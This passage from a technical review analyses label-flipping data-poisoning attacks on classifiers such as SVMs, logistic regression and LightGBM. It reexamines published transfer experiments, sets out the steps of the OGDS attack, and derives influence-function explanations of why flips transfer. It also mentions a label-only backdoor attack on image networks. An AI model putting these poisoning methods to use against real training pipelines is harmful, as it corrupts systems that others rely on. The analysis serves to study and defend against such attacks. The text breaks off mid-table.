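Vasu and colleagues don't say how many random starts they used. If they used one instead of taking the best of 50, that might explain much of the gap. Different values of C or a different step size could also contribute. The same attack on the same type of victim gave results up to 16 points apart, so differences of one or two points between matched and transferred attacks mean very little, and even the 15-point gap for the SVM on the Australian dataset could partly be luck.

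The rerun also shows that PGA doesn't always find the most harmful flips. On Skin, logistic regression had an error of 23.4% when PGA flipped 10% of the labels and 22.9% when it flipped 20%. An attacker allowed to flip 20% could have done more harm by using the 10% set.

### Flips computed for non-linear models

Zhao and colleagues recommend linear surrogates, because flips chosen for non-linear models harmed linear victims much less than flips chosen for linear models harmed non-linear victims. The contrast is clearest between the RBF-kernel SVM and the linear SVM (accuracies in per cent).

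| Dataset | RBF victim, matched attack | RBF victim, flips for the linear SVM | Linear SVM, matched attack | Linear SVM, flips for RBF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australian | 55 | 49 | 40 | 82 |
| Spambase | 54 | 55 | 45 | 83 |
| Skin | 38 | 58 | 56 | 94 |

On Skin, the flips that cut the RBF-kernel SVM's accuracy to 38% left the linear SVM at 94%. A bad search cannot be the reason, because the flips PGA found badly damaged the model it was attacking. At least 32% of all points had untouched labels and were still misclassified by the RBF-kernel SVM. The linear SVM misclassified only 6% of points, so if the attack used its full budget, the linear SVM still gave the true label to at least 24 of every 30 flipped points.

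The same happened to a lesser degree on the other two datasets. Flips chosen for the RBF model left the three linear models with accuracies of 69% to 82% on Australian and 81% to 83% on Spambase, although they were strong attacks on the RBF model itself on both datasets. This is the best-supported failure to transfer in these experiments.

The results for the polynomial kernel are weaker evidence, because PGA did not find good flips for that model on Spambase. Those flips left the linear models at 73% or 74%, slightly below the polynomial model.

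In the other direction, flips for linear models usually harmed the RBF-kernel SVM, but the damage varied widely with the linear model used as the surrogate. On Skin, the RBF model's accuracy was 46% under flips for the LS-SVM, 58% under flips for the linear SVM and 78% under flips for logistic regression, so the advice to use a linear surrogate does not determine how much damage an attacker would do.

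### Victims that reproduce their labels

The nearest-neighbour victim was exactly 70% accurate under all five attacks on the Australian dataset. Its accuracy was between 69% and 71% on Spambase, and on Skin it was 69% or 70% under four attacks and 75% under the fifth. Zhao and colleagues took results like these to mean that attacks computed for different surrogates transfer about equally well to this kind of victim. A simpler explanation is that the flips did not affect the score.

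Zhao and colleagues trained this classifier with MATLAB's default settings. According to MathWorks' *Classification Using Nearest Neighbors*, the default is a single neighbour, and *fitcknn*, the manual page for the training function, describes prediction as a search through the training set for the closest point. Both pages describe current versions, but the function dates from 2014 and the default has probably not changed since the 2016 release that Zhao and colleagues used. When such a classifier is applied to a point from its own training set, the closest point is that point itself, at distance zero, so the classifier returns the point's training label, flipped or not. With 30% of the labels flipped, its predictions on the training set will match 70% of the true labels, whichever ones the attacker flipped.

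This explanation holds only if Zhao and colleagues scored the victim models on the training points. They don't say so for the transfer experiments, but it is very likely. They define the test set for availability attacks as the training points with reversed labels, and they say they compared PGA with ALFA by accuracy on the training set.

The 70% accuracy also suggests that the test points were not new. Suppose they were new, and that a one-neighbour classifier trained on clean labels gets a share a of them right. If flips are equally common among neighbours that would have given the right answer and those that would have given the wrong one, accuracy after the attack is 0.7a + 0.3(1 − a) = 0.3 + 0.4a. This equals 70% only if a is 100%, which is hard to believe on Australian, where logistic regression gets 12% of points wrong.

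Duplicate training points might explain the small departures from 70%. The classifier may match a point to its duplicate instead of to itself, and Skin probably contains many duplicates because it has only three colour values per pixel. The 75% could also mean that the attack flipped only 25% of the labels, since the budget was an upper limit.

When a victim memorises its labels, the three measures of transfer are useless if they are scored on the training set. The accuracy lost is always 30 points, the share kept is always 100% because the matched attack also reduces accuracy by 30 points, and the damage beyond random flips is always zero. These values don't show how the victim would classify new data, where it matters which points were flipped. For example, *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) found that flipping 20% of the labels in MNIST, a set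 of handwritten digits, lowered the accuracy of a random forest (a large group of decision trees that vote) by less than one percentage point and that of logistic regression by about seven. A forest that had memorised its labels would have appeared to lose 20 points if scored on its own training data.

The decision tree in Zhao and colleagues' experiments probably has a milder form of the same problem, because a tree that keeps splitting until its leaves hold only a few points will reproduce most of its training labels. Its accuracy was 62–71% on Australian and Spambase and 67–76% on Skin. The figures below 70% show a small amount of genuine damage.

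So naive Bayes is the only informative victim among the three that were not also surrogates. It summarises each feature with a few numbers per class, so it can't memorise individual points. On Spambase, its accuracy was 33% to 36% under flips chosen for the linear models, 61% under flips chosen for the polynomial kernel and 78% under flips chosen for RBF. Zhao and colleagues write that linear surrogates transferred significantly better on Spambase to the tree, the nearest-neighbour classifier and naive Bayes, but almost all of the evidence for this comes from naive Bayes.

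Memorisation is much less of a concern for the linear victims. A linear model on Skin has only four weights to fit 5,000 labels, so its accuracy on the training points should be close to its accuracy on new ones. Spambase has 4,601 points for 58 weights, and Australian has the fewest points per weight, at 46.

### A second set of tests, with a different attack

Vasu and colleagues tested transfer on five datasets. Logistic regression, an SVM, a nearest-neighbour classifier, naive Bayes and LightGBM each served as both surrogate and victim. LightGBM builds many small decision trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of those before it.

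Their attack, OGDS (Optimized Gradient-based Data Subversion), first narrows the search. The attacker trains LightGBM on the true labels and computes the gradient of each point's loss with respect to its predicted value. A small gradient means LightGBM already fits the point well. The attacker keeps the points with the smallest gradients and a random sample of the others as candidates, together at most 50% to 70% of the training set.

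From there OGDS proceeds much like ALFA:

1. Train the surrogate on the true labels and record its loss on every candidate, with the label kept and with the label flipped.
2. Flip the candidates whose flipped labels fit worst, up to the budget. There is no contaminated model yet, so this amounts to the furthest-first rule.
3. Retrain the surrogate and record the same losses under the new model.
4. Choose the flips again, now favouring labels whose loss is high under the clean model and low under the latest contaminated one.
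5. Repeat steps 3 and 4, and return the set of flips that gave the highest error in any round.

The attack needs only the surrogate's losses, not a formula for how its weights change with a label, so the surrogate can be a model that PGA cannot handle, such as naive Bayes. Step 4 is a linear program, but Vasu and colleagues show that sorting the candidates gives the same answer faster when all flips count equally against the attacker's budget.

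The next table shows the error rates, in per cent, that they report for logistic regression and the SVM with 30% of the labels flipped. A higher number here means more harm. Wine has 130 points and 13 features, and Banknote has 1,372 points and 4 features.

| Dataset | Logistic regression, clean | Logistic regression, matched | Logistic regression, flips for the SVM | SVM, matched | SVM, flips for logistic regression |
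|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wine | 1.5 | 50.8 | 13.8 | 30.0 | 30.0 |
| Australian | 12.2 | 55.1 | 23.2 | 42.2 | 48.3 |
| Spambase | 6.8 | 45.8 | 28.8 | 41.2 | 35.1 |
| Banknote | 1.9 | 53.2 | 40.2 | 35.1 | 31.9 |
| Skin | 8.3 | 43.9 | 7.6 | 29.4 | 31.0 |

Flips chosen for logistic regression harmed the SVM about as much as flips chosen for the SVM itself, and slightly more on Australian and Skin. Flips chosen for the SVM harmed logistic regression much less than flips chosen for logistic regression itself. They did 25% as much damage on Wine, 26% on Australian, 56% on Spambase and 75% on Banknote. On Skin, logistic regression made slightly fewer errors with these flips than with clean labels.

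This contradicts Zhao and colleagues, who found the SVM to be the better surrogate of the two. Over the five datasets together, flips chosen for the SVM did 38% as much damage to logistic regression as flips chosen for logistic regression itself. The figure was higher for flips chosen for the nearest-neighbour classifier (52%), LightGBM (58%) and naive Bayes (63%). Vasu and colleagues noticed the disagreement and concluded that logistic regression is a good surrogate for OGDS and the SVM a better one for PGA.

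The new results have the same scoring problem as the old ones. LightGBM's error as a victim was between 28% and 33% in 24 of 25 cases, as one would expect of a model that reproduces its training labels and is then scored on the same data. Vasu and colleagues appear to have computed their error rates on the entire dataset, even though their algorithm picks the best flips on a separate validation set with clean labels. Every error rate they give for Wine in the transfer experiments matches a whole number of points out of 130, the size of the entire dataset (50.8% is 66 of 130, and 13.8% is 18). The rates for Australian all match whole numbers out of 690 in the same way.

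The reported errors are most probably errors on the training points again. Cross-validation, which scores each point with a model that didn't train on it, would also produce fractions of the full dataset, but LightGBM's results make it less likely. On Wine, LightGBM's error under two of the attacks was exactly 39 of 130, and 39 is the number of labels the attacks were allowed to flip.

The SVM's 30.0% error on Wine therefore isn't evidence that logistic regression's flips transferred to it. The Australian dataset provides better evidence, because the SVM's 48.3% error there means that it misclassified at least 18% of all points even though their labels were true. Spambase gives a similar but weaker result. Vasu and colleagues also don't report the SVM's error when trained on clean data for any of the five datasets, or any results for random flips.

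They argue that OGDS transfers well because each victim's error varied little across surrogates. This doesn't follow, because the error would vary just as little if the victim memorised its labels or was equally resistant to every attack.

The filter also makes the comparison harder to interpret, because all the surrogates choose from candidates that LightGBM has preselected, so their flips will overlap even if the surrogates have nothing in common. Two attackers who each flip 30% of the labels at random will share about 30% of their flips. If both first restrict themselves to the same 60% of the points, they will share about half. On Skin, logistic regression had error rates of 43.7%, 43.8% and 43.9% under flips chosen for the nearest-neighbour classifier, naive Bayes and logistic regression respectively, which suggests that the three attacks flipped mostly the same points. Vasu and colleagues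 attribute the transfer to the filter. Transfer figures for random flips from the filtered candidates would have been a useful control.

### Which kernel did the second study use?

Vasu and colleagues don't state which kernel their SVM used. If it was the RBF kernel, the two studies would mostly agree, because Zhao and colleagues also found that flips chosen for an RBF SVM do little harm to linear models.

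Vasu and colleagues used the scikit-learn library. The manual page for its general SVM class, scikit-learn's *sklearn.svm.SVC*, gives RBF as the default kernel. That alone doesn't establish which kernel they used, since the general class also accepts a linear kernel and the library has a separate class for linear SVMs.

On Skin, the SVM's error stayed between 29.4% and 31.1% under all five attacks, while logistic regression's ranged from 7.6% to 43.9%. This pattern fits an SVM with a narrow RBF kernel better than a linear one. A linear SVM has only four parameters on this dataset and cannot fit thousands of scattered false labels, so its error would probably vary roughly as logistic regression's did. An SVM with a narrow RBF kernel can fit almost any labels, so its error would stay near 30%, as LightGBM's did.

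The other clue is how the SVM's flips affected logistic regression. The table compares the error rates in per cent from the two studies.

| Dataset | PGA, flips for a linear SVM | PGA, flips for an RBF-kernel SVM | OGDS, flips for an SVM of unstated kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australian | 45 | 22 | 23.2 |
| Spambase | 53 | 19 | 28.8 |
| Skin | 41 | 10 | 7.6 |

On all three datasets, the figures for OGDS are closer to those for the RBF kernel. The comparison is rough because the attacks differ, but together with the default setting and the errors on Skin, it suggests that the SVM most likely used an RBF kernel. If so, the results of Vasu and colleagues neither contradict nor confirm the finding that linear SVMs and logistic regression share harmful flips, because their study would contain no linear SVM.

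The failure on Skin may also be due to the SVM's kernel setting. For an RBF kernel, scikit-learn at that time set γ to 1 divided by the number of features, which is ⅓ for Skin. If the colour values kept their usual range of 0 to 255, two pixels that differ by 5 in one colour would have a kernel value of exp(−25/3), or about 0.0002. The SVM would then treat almost all distinct colours as unrelated and fit nearly all training points equally well. OGDS ranks points by how well the surrogate fits them, so it would have had little basis for ranking them. Its flips would have been close to arbitrary, and arbitrary flips barely change a logistic regression with three features and 5,000 points.

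The flips that Vasu and colleagues computed may not have been effective against any model, though this is conjecture. That would make the failure on Skin quite different from the one that Zhao and colleagues found on the same dataset, where flips chosen for an RBF model had a large effect on that model but left linear models unharmed.

### Transfer on a malware dataset

Vasu and colleagues also ran a test on 12,000 files from EMBER, a collection of malicious and harmless programs, with only 10% of the labels flipped. LightGBM's error on validation data rose from 2.2% with clean labels to 29.0% under flips that OGDS had computed for logistic regression, but only to 5.3% under the matched attack. Memorising the false labels can't explain an error of 29.0% when the attacker flipped 10% of them, so LightGBM must have misclassified many files that had no false label.

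This success is odd because logistic regression did little better than guessing on this dataset, with an error of 41.1% on clean labels, compared with 50% for guessing. It is also not much of a black-box attack, because OGDS always uses LightGBM, the same type of model as the victim, to choose its candidates, whatever the surrogate is.

In the same test, transfer depended heavily on the search method, even with the same surrogate, victim and budget. PGA, which also computed flips for logistic regression, raised LightGBM's error only to 7.8% and the nearest-neighbour classifier's error from 18.5% to 19.0%. OGDS raised the nearest-neighbour error to 29.1%, again more than the matched attack did (24.5%). A claim that flips for logistic regression transfer to LightGBM is therefore incomplete without the name of the attack.

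### Other tests of optimised flips

Few other researchers have computed label flips for one model and trained another on them. *Approaching the Harm of Gradient Attacks While Only Flipping Labels* always uses logistic regression as the victim but varies the training procedure. Participants each compute an update to a shared model, and a server combines the updates. The attacker optimises flips on the assumption that the server takes a plain average. The same strategy still lowered accuracy when the server used either of two robust rules, which are supposed to limit the influence of unusual updates. The paper's explanation is that an attacker who can only flip labels is too restricted to produce very unusual updates. The result shows that optimised flips can still do harm when the attacker is wrong about how the victim trains, although it doesn't show transfer between model types.

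*Label Poisoning is All You Need* (2023) comes closer, though with neural networks and a different goal. Its integrity attack, FLIP, changes labels so that the trained network assigns images containing a trigger, such as a small added pattern, to a class the attacker chooses, but behaves normally on other images. When the labels were computed with a ResNet-32, a common type of image network, and the victim was a ResNet-18, changing 1,500 labels made the attack work on 98% of triggered images, with almost no loss of accuracy on ordinary images.

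The two networks belong to one family, so this is a fairly easy case of transfer. FLIP depended more on the attacker's knowledge of the training data than on knowledge of the victim's architecture. If the same holds for SVMs and logistic regression, it would help explain the results on linear models, because Zhao and colleagues and Vasu and colleagues both gave their attackers the complete training set.

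## Why would a flip that harms an SVM also harm logistic regression?

Zhao and colleagues observed transfer between linear models but did not explain it. Calculus partly explains it. Flipping a label pushes the SVM, logistic regression and the LS-SVM in the same direction, −yᵢxᵢ, which depends only on the point's features and true label. The models differ in how far, and partly in which direction, their weights move in response. This difference hardly matters on some data, but on other data it determines whether the flip does any harm.

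### The first-order effect of one flip

Suppose that training point i counts partly with its true label and partly with the opposite one, with weights 1 − zᵢ and zᵢ. Its loss is then (1 − zᵢ)L(mᵢ) + zᵢL(−mᵢ), where mᵢ is its margin. (ALFA splits points between two labels in the same way.) Implicit differentiation, the method behind alfa-cr's gradient, then gives

dw/dzᵢ = −C · cᵢ · H⁻¹ yᵢxᵢ, with cᵢ = −L′(mᵢ) − L′(−mᵢ)

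Here L′ is the slope of the loss, and H is the Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives) of the training objective. For these models, H = I + C · Σⱼ L″(mⱼ) xⱼxⱼᵀ, where the identity matrix I comes from the penalty.

The formula is an example of an influence function, which *Detecting labeling bias using influence functions* (2026) describes as the rate at which a model's parameters change with the weight on one training sample. *DIVINE* (2021) uses an influence function to derive the effect of a single flipped label on logistic regression. *Relabeling Minimal Training Subset to Flip a Prediction* (2023) adds up the effects of several flips to find a small set of labels whose change would reverse one chosen prediction.

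The three losses give the following values.

| Model | Factor cᵢ | Curvature L″ at each point |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 1 | 0.25 on the boundary, 0.05 at a margin of 3 |
| LS-SVM | 4 | 2 everywhere |
| SVM | 2 if the margin is between −1 and 1, otherwise 1 | 0, except at the kink |

In logistic regression, cᵢ is the sum of the probabilities the model gives to the two labels, which is always 1, so the model's confidence in the point cancels out. The same cancellation appears in *Approaching the Harm of Gradient Attacks While Only Flipping Labels*, where the attacker chooses new flips at every training step. The attacker doesn't need H there, because they consider only the next step, not the fully retrained model.

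Splitting a point between two labels also avoids the zero gradients that the SVM had earlier for margins above 1. If 10% of such a point's weight moves to the opposite label, that 10% is on the wrong side of the boundary and affects the model's parameters, so cᵢ is 1.

The table compares the change in w that the formula predicts for a whole flip with the actual change after retraining. It uses the earlier example with three training points (x = 1 and x = 3 labelled +1, x = −1 labelled −1, with C = ½).

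| Model | Flip x = 3: predicted | Flip x = 3: actual | Flip x = 1: predicted | Flip x = 1: actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVM | −1.50 | −1.33 | −1.00 | −0.67 |
| Logistic regression | −0.83 | −0.69 | −0.28 | −0.25 |
| LS-SVM | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.17 | −0.17 |

The new formula correctly ranks x = 3 as the more harmful flip for all three models. PGA's approximate gradient, which uses 2αᵢ in place of C·cᵢ and leaves out H⁻¹, did so only for logistic regression. The new formula is exact for the LS-SVM, however many labels the attacker flips, because neither cᵢ nor H depends on the labels. In the other two models, H changes as the weights move, so the formula will be less reliable with 30% of the labels flipped than with only one flipped.

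### The kink in the hinge loss

*Influence-based Attributions can be Manipulated* (2024) states that influence functions usually require a training objective that is strictly convex and twice differentiable. The SVM's objective is not twice differentiable, because the hinge loss has a kink at a margin of 1. A trained SVM usually has some points exactly at that margin, so this matters in practice.

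When another label changes slightly, a point at the kink with αᵢ strictly between 0 and C keeps its margin of exactly 1 because αᵢ adjusts to compensate. The weights can then move only in directions that leave the margins of all such points unchanged, so H⁻¹ in the formula must be replaced by a projection onto those directions. If there are no such directions, a small change to any label has no effect on the model.

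A point at the kink pins the weights only while its αᵢ stays between 0 and C. Unlike a small change, a whole flip can push several points onto or off the kink, and the formula does not cover that case. If αᵢ starts at exactly 0 or C, the response also depends on the direction of the push. In the three-point example, both points at the kink have αᵢ = C, so the predictions in the table use the response for the direction in which the flip pushes the weights.

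### What makes two models prefer the same flips

Let g be the gradient of the attacker's objective with respect to the weights. To first order, flipping label i raises that objective by

C · cᵢ · yᵢxᵢᵀv, with v = −H⁻¹g

So each linear model ranks the candidate flips by how far yᵢxᵢ extends along a single direction v. If v points the same way for two models, logistic regression and the LS-SVM will rank all flips identically. The SVM's ranking can differ a little even then, because its cᵢ doubles for points inside the margin. (For inserted training points, researchers have measured a related alignment between gradients.)

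The direction v can differ between models because both g and H differ. Models trained on the same clean labels have somewhat different weights, so g differs. H differs because the LS-SVM gives every point the same curvature, while logistic regression's curvature depends mostly on points near the boundary and the SVM's comes only from the penalty and the pinned points. Multiplying by H⁻¹ shrinks the response most in directions where the curvature is high. A flip at an extreme point can therefore move the LS-SVM less than its distance suggests, because the point adds so much to H.

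The differences in H matter less if the data are whitened, meaning that the features are uncorrelated and have equal variance. For the LS-SVM, H is then nearly a multiple of the identity matrix and only changes the size of the response. The common practice of scaling each feature to the same variance only partly whitens the data, because it doesn't remove the correlations.

### Strong regularisation makes transfer exact

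As C approaches 0, H approaches the identity matrix and all scores approach zero. Only the slope of the loss at zero then matters, and the trained weights are approximately

w ≈ −C · L′(0) · Σᵢ y′ᵢxᵢ

where −L′(0) is 1 for the hinge loss, ½ for the logistic loss and 2 for the squared loss. These numbers change the length of w but not its direction. In the limit, the three models make the same predictions whatever labels they receive, so any flips that harm one do exactly the same harm to the others. (This assumes that the penalty covers the offset b, as it does for Zhao and colleagues. With a free offset and classes of unequal size, all three models would end up predicting the larger class everywhere, so they would still agree.)

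The same limit appears in *Learning with Symmetric Label Noise* (van Rooyen, Menon and Williamson, 2015), which studies random label noise. They call the resulting model the centroid classifier, because it compares a new point with the averages of the two classes. They prove that the SVM matches it exactly once the penalty is strong enough, which in the notation used here means C ≤ 1/(nR²), where R is the length of the longest input vector. Below that value every score lies between −1 and 1, so no point reaches the flat part of the hinge loss. They also prove that models trained with a broad class of smooth losses, including the logistic loss, approach the same direction as the penalty grows.

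In this regime, each flip subtracts 2yᵢxᵢ from the sum, so the attacker turns the weights back fastest by flipping the points furthest out along the clean direction. This furthest-first rule did well against linear SVMs in tests by Xiao, Xiao and Eckert.

But the exact result needs very strong regularisation. If the features of the Australian dataset lie between −1 and 1, R² is at most 15, and with 690 points the condition guarantees an exact match only for C below about 0.0001. Zhao and colleagues used C = 1 in their two-dimensional demonstration, but they neither report C for the transfer experiments nor compare different values of it. A provider would also have a reason to avoid such strong regularisation. *The perils of being unhinged* (2021) points out that the centroid classifier can perform as badly as random guessing, even on clean data that a line could separate perfectly. The limit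 explains why strongly regularised linear models should share their harmful flips, and it implies that transfer between them improves as C falls, at least when C is already small. It does not show how well flips transfer at ordinary values of C.

### A flip that reverses every linear model

Whichever of the three losses the provider uses, the attacker knows which half of the space the new weights will lie in. This holds at every C and involves no approximation. Let s′ = Σᵢ y′ᵢxᵢ be the sum from the last formula, with the constant 1 included in each input. At w = 0, the gradient of the training objective is C·L′(0)·s′, and L′(0) is negative for all three losses. The objective is convex, so it can be lower at the trained weights than at zero only if those weights point less than 90° away from s′.

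With a single feature and no offset, this fixes the sign of w and hence every prediction. With more features, symmetry in the data can have the same effect. Take three positives at (3, 0), (1, 1) and (1, −1) and three negatives at the mirror-image points (−3, 0), (−1, −1) and (−1, 1). By symmetry the second weight and the offset are zero, so only the sign of the first weight affects predictions. On clean labels s′ is (10, 0), and all three models classify every point correctly. Flipping the labels of the two far points changes s′ to (−2, 0). The first weight then becomes negative in all three models, and they misclassify all six points relative to the clean labels. With C = 1, the first weight goes from 1.00 to −0.33 in the SVM, from 1.15 to −0.16 in logistic regression and from 0.44 to −0.09 in the LS-SVM.

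The same two flips do much less harm to a one-neighbour classifier. It still gets four of the six training points right because it memorises its labels, and it also correctly labels any new point on the horizontal axis less than 1.75 from the centre, because the nearest training points are unflipped. A far point affects a nearest-neighbour classifier only in its own neighbourhood, rather than everywhere as it does in a linear model.

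In *Minimizing The Misclassification Error Rate Using a Surrogate Convex Loss*, Ben-David, Loker and colleagues (2012) use the same mechanism to show that no convex loss can guarantee a low error rate. Their data lie on a line, with a share ν of the points at −1 and +1, labelled wrongly, and the rest much closer to the centre, at −M and +M, labelled correctly. The best linear classifier gets only the share ν wrong. But if M is below ν/(1 − ν), the few distant points outweigh all the others in s′, and minimising any of the usual convex losses gives a classifier that swaps the labels of the two sides.

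Viewed as an attack, this example is an extreme case of transfer because one set of flips defeats all of these losses. If the attacker can flip only a small share of the labels, the example requires unusual data. With 10% of labels flipped, the other 90% of points would have to lie about nine times closer to the centre than the flipped ones.

On ordinary data, the 30% budget common in experiments is enough to reverse s′ along the clean model's direction. To reverse s′ along any direction, the attacker has to flip points that account for more than half of the total distance along it. Suppose the clean model classifies every point correctly. If the distances from its boundary are spread evenly between zero and some maximum, the furthest 29% of points account for half of the total. If the distances follow one half of a bell curve, the furthest 24% do. This reversal probably explains part of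 why linear victims did so badly in Zhao and colleagues' tests whichever linear surrogate the attacker used. It doesn't explain all of it, because with many features the weights can stay within 90° of s′ and still keep some of the clean model's direction.

### A flip that harms logistic regression but not the SVM

Two sets of weights can each lie within 90° of s′ and still be far apart. In one example, the training data lie on a line, with six negatives at −1, six positives at +1 and one more positive at +10. C is large and the offset is unpenalized. All three models classify the clean data perfectly. The attacker then flips the label of the point at +10. The table shows the retrained models, scored against the true labels.

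| Model | w | b | Score at −1 | Score at +1 | Score at +10 | Points right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVM | 1.00 | 0.00 | −1.00 | 1.00 | 10.00 | 13 of 13 |
| Logistic regression | 0.05 | −0.20 | −0.25 | −0.14 | 0.34 | 7 of 13 |
| LS-SVM | 0.03 | −0.10 | −0.12 | −0.07 | 0.17 | 7 of 13 |

After the flip, logistic regression and the LS-SVM misclassify all six positives at +1. The SVM's weights are unchanged, and it still gives the far point its true label. If the offset is counted as a weight, the weight vectors of the SVM and logistic regression are now about 75° apart.

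The far point pulls w down ten times as hard as a point at distance one, because its score changes by 10 for every unit of w. Under the hinge loss, each of the 12 near points pulls w up with full force until its margin reaches 1, and together they outweigh the far point. They end up at the kink in the loss, where they fix both w and b. Under the logistic loss, a near point pulls only half as hard at a margin of zero and more weakly as its margin grows, while the far point's pull grows with w. The two sides balance at a very small w. The seven negative labels now outnumber the six positive ones, which pushes the offset slightly below zero. Because w is so small, that is enough to put the points at +1 on the wrong side.

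The SVM only narrowly avoids this harm. If the far point were beyond +11 instead of at +10, flipping its label would make a large-C SVM predict the negative class everywhere. Stronger regularisation also removes the SVM's advantage. With the far point at +10 and C below ½, the SVM misclassifies the positives at +1 too, which fits the prediction that the models become more alike as C falls.

In Zhao and colleagues' tests on the Skin dataset, flips computed for the polynomial-kernel SVM harmed logistic regression and the LS-SVM much more than the linear SVM. Flips at a few extreme points could also explain this exception, but that is conjecture. Checking it would require the list of flipped points and the value of C.

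### Weak regularisation brings the SVM and logistic regression together again

The large-C example depends on labels that no linear model can fit, because the flip leaves the positives between two groups of negatives. When the data are separable, meaning that a linear model can fit every label, weak regularisation has the opposite effect. Rosset, Zhu and Hastie prove in *Margin Maximizing Loss Functions* that as the penalty vanishes on separable data, the SVM and logistic regression approach the same direction, the one that keeps the closest points as far from the boundary as possible.

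For the SVM, this is true by definition. For logistic regression, it is true because the weights can grow without limit, and the loss at a large margin m is almost exactly e⁻ᵐ. A point with a margin of 10 then has more than seven times the loss of a point with a margin of 12. As the weights grow, the points with the smallest margins make up most of the total loss, and training depends increasingly on them alone.

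Some people train logistic regression without a penalty. *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017) shows that ordinary gradient descent then still converges to the SVM's direction for almost all separable datasets.

The LS-SVM differs because its squared loss also penalises margins above 1. Rosset and colleagues list polynomial losses among those that need not reach the maximum-margin direction. With more features than points, a weakly regularised LS-SVM will typically give every training point a margin of exactly 1, while the SVM only requires at least 1. The two can differ unless every point is a support vector.

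The theorem can explain transfer only if the data are separable both before and after the attack. Flips usually destroy separability when there are many more points than features. The data in Zhao and colleagues' experiments were probably not separable even before the attack, because logistic regression made errors on clean labels when Vasu and colleagues reran the experiments. The linear victim models also clearly did not fit all of their labels under flips computed for other linear models, so the theorem can't explain those results.

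It could apply to a spam filter with tens of thousands of word counts and only a few thousand messages. Rosset and colleagues note that separability is a mild assumption in very high dimensions, including those that kernels create. A linear SVM and a logistic regression could then both fit all the false labels and, with weak enough regularisation, end up with nearly the same weights. Flips would transfer almost perfectly between them, though the harm to new messages would depend on which labels the attacker chose. Transfer between these two models could therefore be good at both extremes of C and worse in between. None of the published label-flip experiments in the previous section varied C to test this.

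### Random noise and convex losses

A better-known theorem, from *Random classification noise defeats all convex potential boosters* (Long and Servedio, 2009), concerns boosting algorithms, which build a classifier as a weighted vote of simple rules, a kind of linear model. It covers the logistic loss and any other loss that is convex and differentiable, never increases with the margin and falls to zero as the margin grows. For any such loss and any rate of random label flips between 0 and 50%, Long and Servedio construct four points that a linear model can classify perfectly, but where minimising the loss on the noisy labels produces a model that misclassifies two of them.

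All four points are positive. One is at (1, 0), one at (γ, 5γ) and two at (γ, −γ), where γ is a small number. Weights along the first axis would classify all of them correctly, but a noisy copy of the point at (1, 0) would then have a very high loss. The total loss is lower if the first weight stays modest and the weight vector tilts upwards to fit the point at (γ, 5γ), but this misclassifies the two points at (γ, −γ). As in the examples above, a distant point with a false label outweighs several close points with true labels. The construction works only for models without an offset.

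In the theorem, γ depends on the loss and the noise rate, so data that make one loss fail need not make another fail, and the theorem does not establish transfer. As stated, it also excludes the hinge loss, which is not differentiable at 1, and the squared loss, which rises again for large margins. For the squared loss, random flips only shrink the average weights, as shown earlier for the LS-SVM.

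An experiment by van Rooyen and colleagues comes closer to testing transfer. They trained an SVM with almost no regularisation on 800 points drawn from the Long and Servedio construction. Its error averaged 15% when 10% of labels were flipped at random and 38% when 30% were flipped, while the centroid classifier made no errors at either noise level. So an SVM's hinge loss can also fail on this kind of data, and the same noisy labels can leave another linear model unharmed.

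In the other experiment, Long and Servedio ran three boosting algorithms on each of 100 artificial datasets of 4,000 points, with 21 features and 10% of labels flipped at random. A majority vote of the features would have classified every point correctly. Average training error was 33% for AdaBoost, 30% for LogitBoost (which uses the logistic loss) and 27% for MadaBoost, whose loss grows linearly for misclassified points, like the hinge loss. Even if these errors were measured against the flipped labels, at least 17% of all points, on average, had correct labels and were still misclassified by each algorithm. The same flips therefore harmed models with three different losses, although the data were built to produce that result.

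The shared weakness may come from the models being linear rather than from their losses. Mansour, Nock and Williamson (2023), in *Random Classification Noise does not defeat All Convex Potential Boosters*, argue that the linear model class is the source of Long and Servedio's negative result. A linear model that moves its boundary to fit one distant mislabeled point has to move it for every other point too, whereas a more flexible model can fit that point's false label without changing its other predictions. van Rooyen and colleagues similarly show that, with unlimited data and no restriction on the shape of the boundary, a model trained with any sensible loss withstands random flips. This fits the finding that flips chosen for an RBF-kernel SVM fail to harm linear models, since flips that work on a flexible model need not push a linear one in any consistent direction. However, the theory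 concerns random noise, so it supports this explanation only indirectly.

### How far the worst cases apply to ordinary data

The negative theorems prove that bad datasets exist, not that they are common. Van Rooyen and colleagues found that flipping 30% of labels at random raised a linear SVM's error only from 5% to 8% on a housing dataset. On the iris dataset, the error rose from zero to 17%, but it varied so much between trials (a standard deviation of 20 points) that the average is a poor guide to any single trial. Neither result is close to the 50% error in the constructed example. An attacker who chooses the flips can do far more damage than random noise, but can only use the distant points that the data contain.

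Ben-David and colleagues also prove a guarantee that, unlike the results on random noise, covers flips chosen by an attacker. Suppose all inputs lie within a distance of 1 from the centre, and some linear classifier separates the clean data with a gap of at least 1/B on each side of its boundary. If the attacker flips a share ν of the labels, an unpenalised SVM will disagree with at most a share (B + 1)ν of the labels it is trained on. This is because the clean classifier has a hinge loss of at most B + 1 on each flipped point and zero on the others, and the SVM's total loss can't be higher than the clean classifier's. With a gap of 0.2 and 2% of labels flipped, the SVM disagrees with at most 12% of its training labels, so its error on the true labels is at most 14%. With 30% flipped, the bound on disagreement is 180%, which guarantees nothing.

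For the logistic loss, their worst case also grows roughly in proportion to B. For the squared loss it grows with B², which suggests that flips harmless to an SVM could ruin an LS-SVM. But the constants in their bounds are loose. Their lower bound for squared losses, ν(B − 1)²/128, exceeds the SVM's guarantee only when B is above about 130. Because that bound stops at an error of one eighth, the attacker's budget would also have to be below 0.1% of the labels. At the budgets in published attacks, the theory doesn't establish which of the three linear models is safest. It does show that a provider can't make a linear filter safe on all data just by switching from one convex loss to another.

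## What predicts transfer when the attacker inserts new training points?

The best-developed predictors of transfer come from research on attacks that insert training points and adjust their inputs step by step, so these predictors apply to label flipping only by analogy.

The two attacks do begin similarly. In the experiments in *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization* (Muñoz-González et al.), each inserted point starts as a copy of a training point with the label flipped, before the attacker moves it. To first order, the copy pushes the weights in the same direction as a real flip, but with a different strength. A flip's strength is the factor cᵢ from the previous section, −L′(m) − L′(−m). A copy's strength is only −L′(−m), because the original point stays in the training set with its true label.

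| Model | Margin 0: flip | Margin 0: copy | Margin 3: flip | Margin 3: copy |
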